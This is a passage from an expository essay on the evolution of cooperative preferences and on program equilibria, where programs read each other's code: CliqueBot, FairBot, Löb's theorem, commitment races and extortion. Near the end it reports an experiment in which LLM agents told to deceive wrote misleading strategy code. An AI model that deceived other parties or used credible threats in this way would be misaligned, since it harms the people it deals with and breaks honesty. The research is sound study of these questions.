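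A forgiving conscience also fails. People who feel guilt worth 1.5 when they cheat a cooperator, as in the assurance game described earlier, are willing to cooperate with anyone who is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Mutants can exploit this tolerance by defecting a third of the time, which earns them an average of 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3, or about 2.33.

Guilt worth exactly 1 closes the gap because it cancels the gain from cheating. People with this much guilt are willing to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate, but they defect if there is any doubt. Because they are this strict, no mutant can get more than 2 from them. Full transparency therefore selects for an efficient outcome.

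Sometimes no population is stable even when everyone is fully transparent. Suppose the payoff for cheating a cooperator were 6 instead of 3. Two people using the same strategy would then do best by each cooperating at random five times in six, for an average of about 2.08 each. But people randomize only if they are indifferent between the two actions. If mutants also cooperate five times in six, the others remain indifferent, so they might as well cooperate with the mutants every time. The mutants would then average about 2.67, so the only efficient outcome is unstable, and mutants using the handshake can invade a population with an inefficient one.

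Efficient outcomes can also be very unequal. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the model to people with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. When two people divide $10, every division they agree on is efficient, including one that leaves the responder with $1. In this setting, visibility selects against rejected offers but does not generally select for fair ones.

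### Preferences about the other person

Dekel and colleagues consider every preference over outcomes, but people also care whom they are dealing with. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, Herold and Kuzmics (2009) kept the rest of the model and let preferences depend on the opponent's type. They show that the efficiency result then no longer holds, and almost any symmetric outcome can be stable as long as it gives players more than their minmax payoff, which is the most a player can secure when the opponent is trying to keep that payoff as low as possible.

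In the standard prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 0, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect in return. Members of a hypothetical population cooperate with one another only 10% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.2, and defect against anyone whose preferences differ from theirs. Handshaking mutants who enter this population get 2 from one another but at most 0 from everyone else. They earn more than the incumbents only if they make up more than about 9% of the whole population, so a small group dies out.

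The handshake worked in the earlier model because the existing population had no reason to react to it. Herold and Kuzmics point out that it was not really secret, since people could see the mutants but cared only about outcomes. Once people can resent outsiders, resentment can protect a bad arrangement as well as a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma, people need only recognize that someone is an outsider, without being able to read his preferences. Mutual defection is the one outcome that this hostility cannot clearly protect, because defectors already get the minmax payoff and can inflict nothing worse on an outsider.

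### Rare glimpses and constant blur

If each player sees the other's preferences with probability p, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is stable in the standard prisoner's dilemma for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mutual defection is unstable because mutants can use the handshake, each cooperating when he recognizes the other as a mutant. Two mutants who meet then average 2p each, which is more than the 0 they would get from mutual defection, even if p is 1%.

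But such mutants must be capable of extraordinarily strong guilt. A mutant who recognizes another knows that the other will recognize him only with probability p and will otherwise defect. If cooperating lowers his own payoff by 1, he will prefer to cooperate only if cheating a cooperator would make him feel as bad as losing more than 1/p. When p is 1%, that means more than 100. Dekel and colleagues include such people because they allow every possible preference, but natural selection can act only on the feelings that mutation produces.

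Mutual cooperation fails for a different reason. The strict people who sustain it at p = 1 defect at the slightest doubt, so if a few defectors appear, they stop cooperating with anyone they cannot read. More tolerant people keep cooperating, but mutants can then cheat them as often as they will tolerate. Heller and Mohlin reached the same conclusion about partly visible types. Heifetz and colleagues trace the problem to the prisoner's dilemma having no outcome that is both efficient, which stability requires when types are visible, and a Nash equilibrium, which it requires when they are hidden.

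The instability of mutual defection at low p depends on people occasionally seeing each other's preferences clearly, as they do in this model. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) considers people who instead get a signal that carries almost no information about the other's preferences. Mutual defection is then stable no matter how often the signal arrives, as is every other strict Nash equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by changing strategy).

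The difference comes from how common conditional cooperators must be before they start to spread, which depends on the mistakes they make. A conditional cooperator who gets rare but perfect glimpses of others' preferences, and defects whenever he sees nothing, never mistakes a defector for a fellow cooperator. The threshold is then zero, so a single pair of mutants can start to spread. If everyone instead gets a signal that is right 90% of the time, conditional cooperators must exceed 6.25% of the population. Below that share, most of the people they take for fellow cooperators are defectors.

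Human faces and voices are much closer to a constant but imprecise signal of preferences than to a rare but perfect one. A small group of cooperators among early humans would therefore have had more trouble than Dekel and colleagues' result suggests, unless its members mostly met one another.

### When nobody can see anything

If people's preferences are hidden and they meet at random, everyone faces the same mixture of behavior, whatever their own preferences. Someone who maximizes his own fitness against that mixture therefore does at least as well as anyone with different preferences.

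*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) examines hidden preferences among people who interact in small groups drawn from a larger population. Selfish preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, meaning that they prevail from any starting mixture. This result requires the groups to be small compared with the population. An earlier version of the paper also covers visible preferences. In that case, plausible forms of concern for how others are doing can destabilize selfishness, and in large enough groups they can do so from any starting point.

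Hidden preferences do not have to be selfish, however. *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 2001), as Herold and Kuzmics summarize it, finds that people end up behaving as if they cared only about fitness. In a population of defectors, a person who would feel terrible about cheating a cooperator never meets one. Like the honest trustees whom nobody trusted, he loses nothing by having a conscience, so it may persist or disappear by chance.

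Opacity can still produce good outcomes. Dekel and colleagues show that every strict equilibrium is stable when p = 0. In the game with two methods, a population can settle on the new method without moral feeling or mind-reading, because anyone who departs from it loses. But a population that uses the old method will keep using it, because mutants who would like to switch together cannot recognize one another.

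### Meeting one's own kind

These conclusions about hidden types assume that people meet at random. But relatives, neighbors and members of the same church often have similar values and deal with one another. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that when similar people meet more often than they would by chance, a partly moral preference can be stable even though preferences are private.

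They measure how far like meets like with an index of assortativity, r. It is how much likelier a person is to meet someone of a rare type if she has that type herself than if she does not. Random meeting gives r = 0, and r = 1 means that people meet only their own type. Let π(a, b) be the fitness of someone who does a when the other person does b. The people whom Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* maximize

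(1 − m)π(a, b) + mπ(a, a).

The first part is self-interest. The second is what the person would get if everyone acted as she does, an idea Alger and Weibull take from Immanuel Kant's ethics. The number m is the degree of morality, and selection favors m = r.

In the proof, a rare mutant does a in a population that does b. He meets another mutant with probability r, so his average fitness is (1 − r)π(a, b) + rπ(a, a). People with m = r already choose the action that maximizes this expression, so a mutant can at most match their fitness.

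In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a person's own payoff by 1 whatever the other does, but raises the payoff each would get if both acted alike from 0 to 2. A person therefore cooperates if 2m > 1 − m, that is, if m is above 1/3. In an earlier version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate r for several kinds of relationship. It is 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their values from their parents, which is enough for cooperation, but 1/4 for half-siblings, which is too low.

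If a share s of couples separate after their first child and have the next with someone new, r between siblings is 1/2 − s/4. Siblings then cooperate as long as r stays above 1/3, which means fewer than two thirds of couples separate. Outside influences lower r more. If each child independently takes its values from a random adult one time in five, and from a parent otherwise, r falls to 0.8²/2 = 0.32, just under the threshold. Business partners who learned their values at school would cooperate only if they formed more than a third of their partnerships with former schoolmates.

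The model predicts that the same person will be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in an anonymous market, because r differs between the two settings. This plausibly describes many people. It explains less well why someone would return a stranger's lost envelope, since r should be lowest between strangers.

This morality also differs from altruism. Alger and Weibull describe a country in which everyone always takes the first of two actions and gets some payoff between 0 and 1, say 0.5. If one person takes the second action while the other takes the first, the one who takes the second gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both take the second, they get nothing. A selfish visitor takes the second action, because 1 is more than 0.5, and the local he meets gets 2. A visitor with m = 1 does what would be best if everybody did it, so he takes the first action 60% of the time. The local then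 averages only 1.1, so he does better with the selfish visitor.

### Choosing partners without reading them

People in *Homo Moralis* can't choose whom they meet, but in Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026) they can. An arrangement is stable in their model if each pair is playing an equilibrium and no two people would both rather leave their partners for each other. Partners can agree to flip a coin to decide who takes which role, which amounts to taking turns.

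This matters in games where the best joint result is unequal. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, two selfish people get 3 each, although the pair could get 10 in total if one took 8 and the other 2. People who care only about the total do achieve 10, but they don't mind being the one who gets 2, so others take advantage of them. Wang and Wu find two kinds of preference that avoid both problems when types are visible:

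- *Morally constrained selfish* people insist on the highest total and then want as much of it as they can get. If they keep ending up with 2, they leave, find one another and take turns, for an average of 5.
- *Parochial efficient* people want the highest total too, but only when they are dealing with their own type. Dealings with anyone else are worth nothing to them. They pair up with one another and also average 5.

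Altruists do better when people choose their partners than when they meet at random. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation produces the highest total payoff and splits it equally. Wang and Wu's results imply that, with partner choice and visible types, people who simply maximize the total do at least as well as any other type. They prefer one another to selfish partners, so they leave selfish partners.

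When types are hidden, the morally constrained selfish can get stuck in the worse of two roles. Suppose the roles pay 4 and 2. Two such people could leave and take turns, averaging 3 each. But suppose only a fraction q of the people who look like them share their preferences, and the rest would always claim the better role, so their partner would average 1. Leaving is then worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. If q is below one half, that is less than the 2 they already get, so they stay.

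Parochial people will leave a partner from outside their group for any chance of finding their own kind, because they care nothing for that partner. Wang and Wu prove that parochial people do at least as well as any rival type in every game, even when types are hidden. So in this model, the preference that survives best when types are hidden combines generosity within the group with complete indifference to outsiders.

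Preferences in this model are only partly hidden, though. People carry public labels, and everyone knows what share of each type carries each label. In a prisoner's dilemma, Wang and Wu's theorem requires everyone who shares a label with parochial people to cooperate, which selfish people will not do. The two types must therefore end up with different labels, which lets anyone tell them apart. Wang and Wu suggest informally that the labels might separate as people reveal their types by whom they leave and how they then behave. But a selfish person would have good reason to want the cooperators' label, and their definition of stability includes no move by which he could acquire it.

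## What can agents that read one another's code achieve?

Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, even if their owners care only about their own payoffs. Copying a whole program means copying what it does, whereas a selfish person can copy a cooperator's label and stay selfish. Reading each other's code also lets programs enforce lopsided bargains and threats.

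In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson made an early attempt to write moral dispositions as programs. His approximation of constrained maximization, described earlier, was circular because each program's move depended on the other's. Researchers have tried three ways around this: comparing the two programs' code, proving what the other program will do, and running the other program.

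### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's code and then makes a move in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest program that supports cooperation is known as CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine: cooperate
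    otherwise: defect
```

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the CliqueBot idea to Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). Moshe Tennenholtz used it again in the 2004 paper that defined program equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 0 against an opponent that always defects.

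CliqueBot is a green beard that falsebeards cannot imitate, because the mark and the behavior are the same text. But it also defects against programs that would have cooperated. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing a comment is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. A comment is a note for human readers and has no effect on what a program does, but changing it makes the two texts differ. CliqueBots written in different programming languages also defect against each other. Designers who want their CliqueBots to cooperate must therefore agree on every character in advance, which strangers are unlikely to do.

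### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical logic instead of comparing texts. Their FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with me: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets a copy of itself, since each copy seems to need the other to cooperate first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members were asked this question, roughly 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs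 would defect.

Both FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove P. Here, P is the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, and the proof system can prove this from their code. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so the FairBots find it and cooperate.

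This looks like getting something for nothing. The argument behind it, which Critch and colleagues set out for this case, has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can verify that it does, and combining this fact with S itself gives a proof that both will cooperate.
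3. A FairBot that finds a proof of the other's cooperation cooperates. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S means, so this reasoning is a proof of S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k characters, which implies that FairBots still cooperate with each other if k is large enough. They also cooperate with quite different programs, provided those programs cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that their opponent will. Checking every possible string of characters would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues note that a program could try the proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost at once. A harder problem is that some opponents are too complicated to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based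 Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network.

### Programs that run their opponents

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it, which works even if nobody understands the code. But if two programs do nothing except run each other, they never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that sometimes cooperates without checking:

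```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent against me and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Eventually one of the runs cooperates without running the other program. The program that started that run copies its move, and so does each earlier program in the chain, so the original two cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

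The unconditional part gives defectors something to exploit, so ε can't be too large. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability y. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y. With the standard payoffs, each act of cooperation gives the other player 3 and lowers one's own payoff by 1, so the opponent gets

3[ε + (1 − ε)y] − y = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)y.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's payoff rises with y, so the opponent does best to cooperate every time and get 2. A program that always defects gets 3ε, which is only 0.3 when ε is 10% and exceeds 2 only when ε is above 2/3. The limit on ε is lower when cooperation is less productive. If each act of cooperation gave the other player only 1.25, the limit would be 20%.

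A very small ε has a different drawback, which is that the programs take longer to finish. With ε at 10%, two programs go through nine nested runs on average before one cooperates without running the other, and at 1% they go through 99. With three players, the runs can multiply without end. If each program runs both of the others 90% of the time, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average.

A program could run just one of the other two, chosen at random, but that may not reveal whom to punish. If player 2 defects in the simulation, it may be cheating or punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues avoid both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines the number of levels of simulation. Each program can then run all the others and still finish.

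### Do different cooperative programs get along?

Unlike CliqueBot, some more flexible programs can cooperate with programs that differ from them. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that GroundedFairBot will cooperate, and GroundedFairBot copies whatever FairBot does. A proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would therefore lead both programs to cooperate, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

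Oesterheld extends the result to PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator did.

GroundedFairBot nearly fails PrudentBot's test because it cooperates with probability ε even with pure defectors. The test has to allow for this, so if ε is 10%, PrudentBot can require at most a 90% chance that its opponent would defect against a defector. With that adjustment, any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, so designers don't have to agree on a single program text or even a single method. CliqueBot is incompatible with all of these programs.

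Oesterheld's proofs ignore limits on how long the programs can search, but these limits matter for PrudentBot. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot would defect against a defector, which means proving that FairBot's search would fail. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) constructed a PrudentBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. If all programs have the same limit, nobody knows whether a proof that a search fails will fit within it. If it fits, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Otherwise, it defects against both, and they defect too.

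### Rules that look kinder than they are

Critch and colleagues collected several cases in which the outcome is the opposite of what a program's design suggests. One of their programs gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt:

```
CUPOD(opponent):     # cooperate unless proof of defection
    if there is a proof that opponent defects against me: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

When k is large, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot. CUPOD never exploits another program, because it defects only after proving that the other will defect. But a proof that two CUPODs will defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, just as it implies that a proof of cooperation exists for two FairBots.

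The limit on proof length can change the outcome of a game. If CUPOD can search only proofs of up to 10 characters, it finds no proof that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and ends up with −1. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would exploit CUPOD but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it using a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot turns it into CUPOD. The proof system in their model treats the two words alike, so swapping them throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

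Another program is meant to protect itself by defecting if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against everyone, including an unconditional cooperator, with which Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore also establish that "if it cooperates, the other defects", and this would make the program defect, so the prediction that it will defect is self-fulfilling against any opponent.

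These results suggest that making minds readable can change which dispositions produce cooperation. Critch and colleagues apply this idea to institutions. Two companies may cooperate only because neither knows enough about the other to expect defection, and they could stop when they open their books to each other. Companies planning to do this would be wise to adopt a rule more like FairBot's first. Under that rule, it also helps to be easy to understand, since FairBot defects against a cooperative program whose code is too complex for it to analyze.

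### What readable code can enforce

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, which describes all the payoffs that equilibria can support. As Cooper and colleagues state it, these are the payoffs that the players can produce by choosing their strategies independently and that give each player at least the minmax payoff described earlier. The proof uses programs like CliqueBot, which do their part if everyone has submitted the agreed programs and punish anyone who hasn't.

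Kalai and colleagues proved a version of Tennenholtz's theorem, published in 2010, for many kinds of commitment device. *Program equilibria and discounted computation time* (2009) notes that this version covers correlated play, so players can also, for example, toss a coin to decide who gets the larger share. Programs that run each other can achieve nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem if they share random numbers, but Cooper and colleagues show that they cannot achieve all of those outcomes without them.

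These theorems allow many outcomes besides fair cooperation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, suppose Ann's program cooperates 40% of the time if Ben has submitted the agreed program and always defects otherwise. Ben's program always cooperates with Ann's exact program and defects against any other. Ann gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, and Ben gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Either player would get at most 0 by submitting a different program, so this is a program equilibrium.

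Bargaining allows even more outcomes. Suppose Ann's and Ben's programs each demand part of $10, and both get nothing if the demands total more than $10. Each program can leave the other with nothing by demanding all $10, so an even split is an equilibrium, and so is $9 for Ann and $1 for Ben. They can even end up with $3 each and waste the other $4, if each program demands $3 when the other is the agreed program and $10 when it isn't. Without readable code, that outcome would not be an equilibrium, because either player could demand $7 and get it.

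Readable code can also make threats credible. Suppose Ann can wreck Ben's warehouse, which would cost her $1 and him $5. Suppose also that her program wrecks it unless Ben's program pays her $4, and that his program pays only if it finds exactly that threat in her code. Neither gains by changing programs, because Ben would lose $5 instead of $4 if he stopped paying, and Ann would lose the $4 if she dropped the threat.

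In another equilibrium, Ben's program never pays, whatever Ann's code contains, and Ann leaves the warehouse alone. So readable code supports both extortion and refusal to give in to it, and the folk theorem does not determine which will happen. Herold and Kuzmics similarly found that when preferences are visible, hostility to outsiders could protect almost any arrangement.

### Racing to commit first

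If Ben's program reads Ann's and accepts whatever is left over, Ann does best to submit a program that demands $9 without reading anything. Ben then gets $1, which is better than nothing. If Ben had committed first, he could have had the $9. Both players therefore have a reason to bind themselves before they learn the other's move. Some AI researchers call this a commitment race. The players risk both making large demands at once, like Schelling's bargainers who swore to incompatible prices by letter.

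Suppose each player chooses between a stubborn program that demands $9 and a responsive one that takes what is left. Two responsive programs split the money evenly. In one equilibrium, each player chooses the stubborn program with probability s. A stubborn program gets 9(1 − s) on average, and a responsive one gets 5(1 − s) + s. These are equal when s is 80%. Both programs are then stubborn 64% of the time, and each player gets $1.80 on average, when two responsive programs would have earned them $5 each.

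This worry applies mainly when agents are dividing gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits early to defection only ensures that FairBot defects too. The useful commitment there is to cooperate if the other program will. A program has to read its opponent to carry that out, so it gains nothing by committing before it reads.

Even in bargaining, a program that reads its opponent can still resist an unfair demand. Ben's program could ask for half and accept a demand for $9 only half the time. Ann would then average $4.50 by demanding $9, less than the $5 she could get from an even split. Ben can make any demand d above $5 worse for Ann than an even split by accepting it with a probability slightly below 5/d. Accepting only some of the time also limits the damage when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If Ann asks for $6 and Ben thinks she deserves only $4, his program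 can accept just under two thirds of the time, so they usually still reach a deal.

Ben's policy earns him an average of 50 cents against a stubborn program, when he could have had $1. It protects him only if Ann takes it into account before she commits. If she commits too hastily to do that, the policy punishes her without having deterred her, and both end up with less. So the possibility of a race to commit is still worrying, even if sensible policies exist.

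Programs could also include a fallback for when their demands clash. If both contain the same clause, they could toss a coin to decide whose demand is met, so that two demands for $9 would yield an average of $5 each instead of nothing. Ann and Ben wouldn't have to agree on what is fair, but they would have to adopt compatible clauses, and they could disagree just as strongly about the odds of the coin toss.

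### Language models as readers and authors

Reading code is harder in practice than in these models. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted arbitrary programs that could read one another's source code. Attempts to analyze opponents went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models may make reading code practical.

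Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict what a program will do. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To check that the models weren't relying on telling names, the researchers also removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, then scrambled nearly all the names in the code. These are some of the results:

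| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best of these models, which are now more than a year old, scored well above the 60% accuracy that conditional cooperators needed in the earlier calculation. But the test was easier than recognizing a trustworthy program in a real encounter. It counted both unconditional cooperators and careful reciprocators as cooperative, and nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader. The models may also have seen well-known strategies during training. They did worse on programs that made random choices.

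Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent when that would help. In each of ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new Python program that could read the opponent's current code. The programs then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and repeated the experiment with a more complicated coin-collecting game.

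All three kinds of agent generally earned the most when paired with cooperative agents. Deceptive and purely self-interested agents exploited the cooperative ones to some extent, but the deceptive agents failed to do substantially better than their opponents. In a second model's classification of the strategies, only deceptive agents regularly wrote code whose main purpose was to mislead. Readable code therefore doesn't stop agents from trying to deceive, because a reader may misunderstand even code that reveals everything the program will do.

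The experiment gives only limited support to the theory of program equilibrium. The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many turned into variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. The agents still reacted to what they read between stages, since the classifier judged only 9.9% of later strategies to have developed independently of the opponent's previous program. But much of the cooperation may have come from repeated play.

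Glass removed repetition and replaced the code with plain language, so each strategy was a short document explaining when to share. One player, the dictator, had 60 units and could split them equally with the recipient or take everything. Glass measured payoffs on a scale with diminishing returns, on which sharing lowered the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raised the recipient's by about 3.43. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the dictator's strategy. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself, so each pair in effect played a prisoner's dilemma.

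A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those who would share with it, came first of the nine with a total of 59.1. One that always shared got 48.1, and one that always took got 40.4. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them, so the choice of model has little effect on the results. The results do depend on which strategies Glass included, and most of those rewarded some form of cooperation.

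The results also depend on how the models resolve ambiguity. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as they are when two imitators meet. The models chose sharing, so some of the cooperation in Glass's game came from how they read the strategies rather than from the strategies themselves. Two copies of FairBot don't face this ambiguity, because Löb's theorem determines what they will do.

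Cooperative strategies did not always cooperate with each other, even when they read each other correctly. The second-place strategy took from anyone who gave to selfish players, on the grounds that such generosity keeps selfishness profitable. The third-place strategy treated each player as that player would treat someone who always gives, which protects the generous from exploitation. Each shared with a copy of itself and with Mirror, but they took from each other because they treated unconditional givers differently.

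## How much transparency does cooperation need?

Programs can cooperate without reading each other's code in full. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, fairly cautious programs cooperated once a signal removed about half of their uncertainty about which program they were facing. But a signal that reveals a lot about an opponent is still useless if it doesn't show what the opponent will do. The same limit applies to other kinds of partial transparency, such as a similarity score, a leaked decision or a record of past behavior.

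### Beliefs in place of code

Instead of its opponent's code, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The actual opponent determines this belief. If the belief always assigns 100% to the right program, the game is the usual one with readable code. If every opponent produces the same belief, the belief carries no information about the opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

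A program designed for readable code needs some way to act on a belief about which program it faces. In this model, it works out which candidates it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called the caution parameter. Suppose FairBot is given the belief that its opponent is 60% likely to be another FairBot, 25% likely to be an unconditional cooperator and 15% likely to be an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.85, and FairBot cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but defects if it is 0.9. If it cooperates and the opponent turns out to be the defector, it gets −1, so FairBot is no longer safe from exploitation.

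### Which programs spread

Duclaux and colleagues let eight programs compete under replicator dynamics, using the standard payoffs. Four are an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, FairBot and CUPOD. The other four run their opponent against one or both of the unconditional programs and respond to the result. One of these, TitForTatBot, treats its opponent the way the opponent treats an unconditional cooperator.

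With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. FairBots can spread among defectors through the "secret handshake", cooperating with each other while defecting against defectors.

FairBot survived in every population, with a share of at least 15%, but it rarely took over completely. In 955 of the populations, it ended up alongside unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBots, because all three get 2 from one another. FairBot protects the others by making defection less profitable. If unconditional cooperators make up a share u of the population and the rest are FairBots, a defector gets 3u on average, which is more than 2 only when u is above two thirds.

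### A sharp threshold

Duclaux and colleagues then made the beliefs about the opponent's identity less precise in two ways. One version gave more probability to programs that behave like the actual opponent, and the other gave more to programs with similar code. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 48%, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as if three of the eight programs were equally likely and the rest were ruled out.

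When caution was 0.8 and the signal was based on behavior, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. This table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Signal based on behavior | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
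| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below each threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where the signal was based on behavior. In those ranges, the populations cycled endlessly among four programs, and both players cooperated in only about a fifth of encounters.

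The threshold is sharp partly because a program always forms the same belief about a given opponent. As transparency increases, the total probability it assigns to acceptable opponents gradually rises. When that probability reaches the caution level, the program switches from always defecting against that opponent to always cooperating with it. People who form a different impression of someone each time they meet would probably change less abruptly.

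The programs also didn't use all the information in their beliefs. Under both of Duclaux and colleagues' formulas, the actual opponent gets the highest probability whenever the signal carries any information, so a program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would identify every opponent. The table therefore shows how clear a signal has to be for programs that follow this rule, and a better rule could work with a less clear signal. All the programs in a simulation were also equally cautious, so the results don't show how cautious programs would become if selection acted on caution too.

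These results look more favorable to cooperation than those of Dekel and colleagues, who found that partial visibility made mutual cooperation unstable in their model. The main difference is that their model allowed every conceivable mutant, whereas each program here had only seven rivals.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency simulations with other sets of programs to check how much the choice of programs matters. Every population still reached full cooperation with sets of seven and twelve programs, but only 97.5% did with a set of ten. The ten included a program that recognizes FairBot's exact code, defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Defectors get 3 from this program and FairBot gets 0, so FairBot has trouble recovering once it is rare. The set of twelve added CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. CIMCIC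 can fill FairBot's role, and the program that defects against FairBot doesn't defect against CIMCIC because CIMCIC's code is different.

Some of the results also depend on whether a proof that a search fails can fit within the length limit, which is an unsolved question. FairBot needs such a proof to cooperate with two of the other seven programs, and the figures above assume that it doesn't fit. If it does, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency, and the rest are still defecting when the simulation ends. When transparency is partial, high levels of it still lead to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Within this model, we can therefore be fairly confident that ample transparency supports cooperation, but not in the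 48% figure.

### Information that makes no difference

Duclaux and colleagues also proved that some signals have no effect on the outcome. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if she can always switch to a program that looks the same to her opponent and makes any move she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the equilibrium outcomes of the program game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

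To see why, suppose that Ann's and Ben's programs cooperate with each other. If Ann swaps hers for one that looks the same to Ben's program but defects, Ben's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so Ann gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any other outcome in which a player would gain by changing their move, which leaves only mutual defection.

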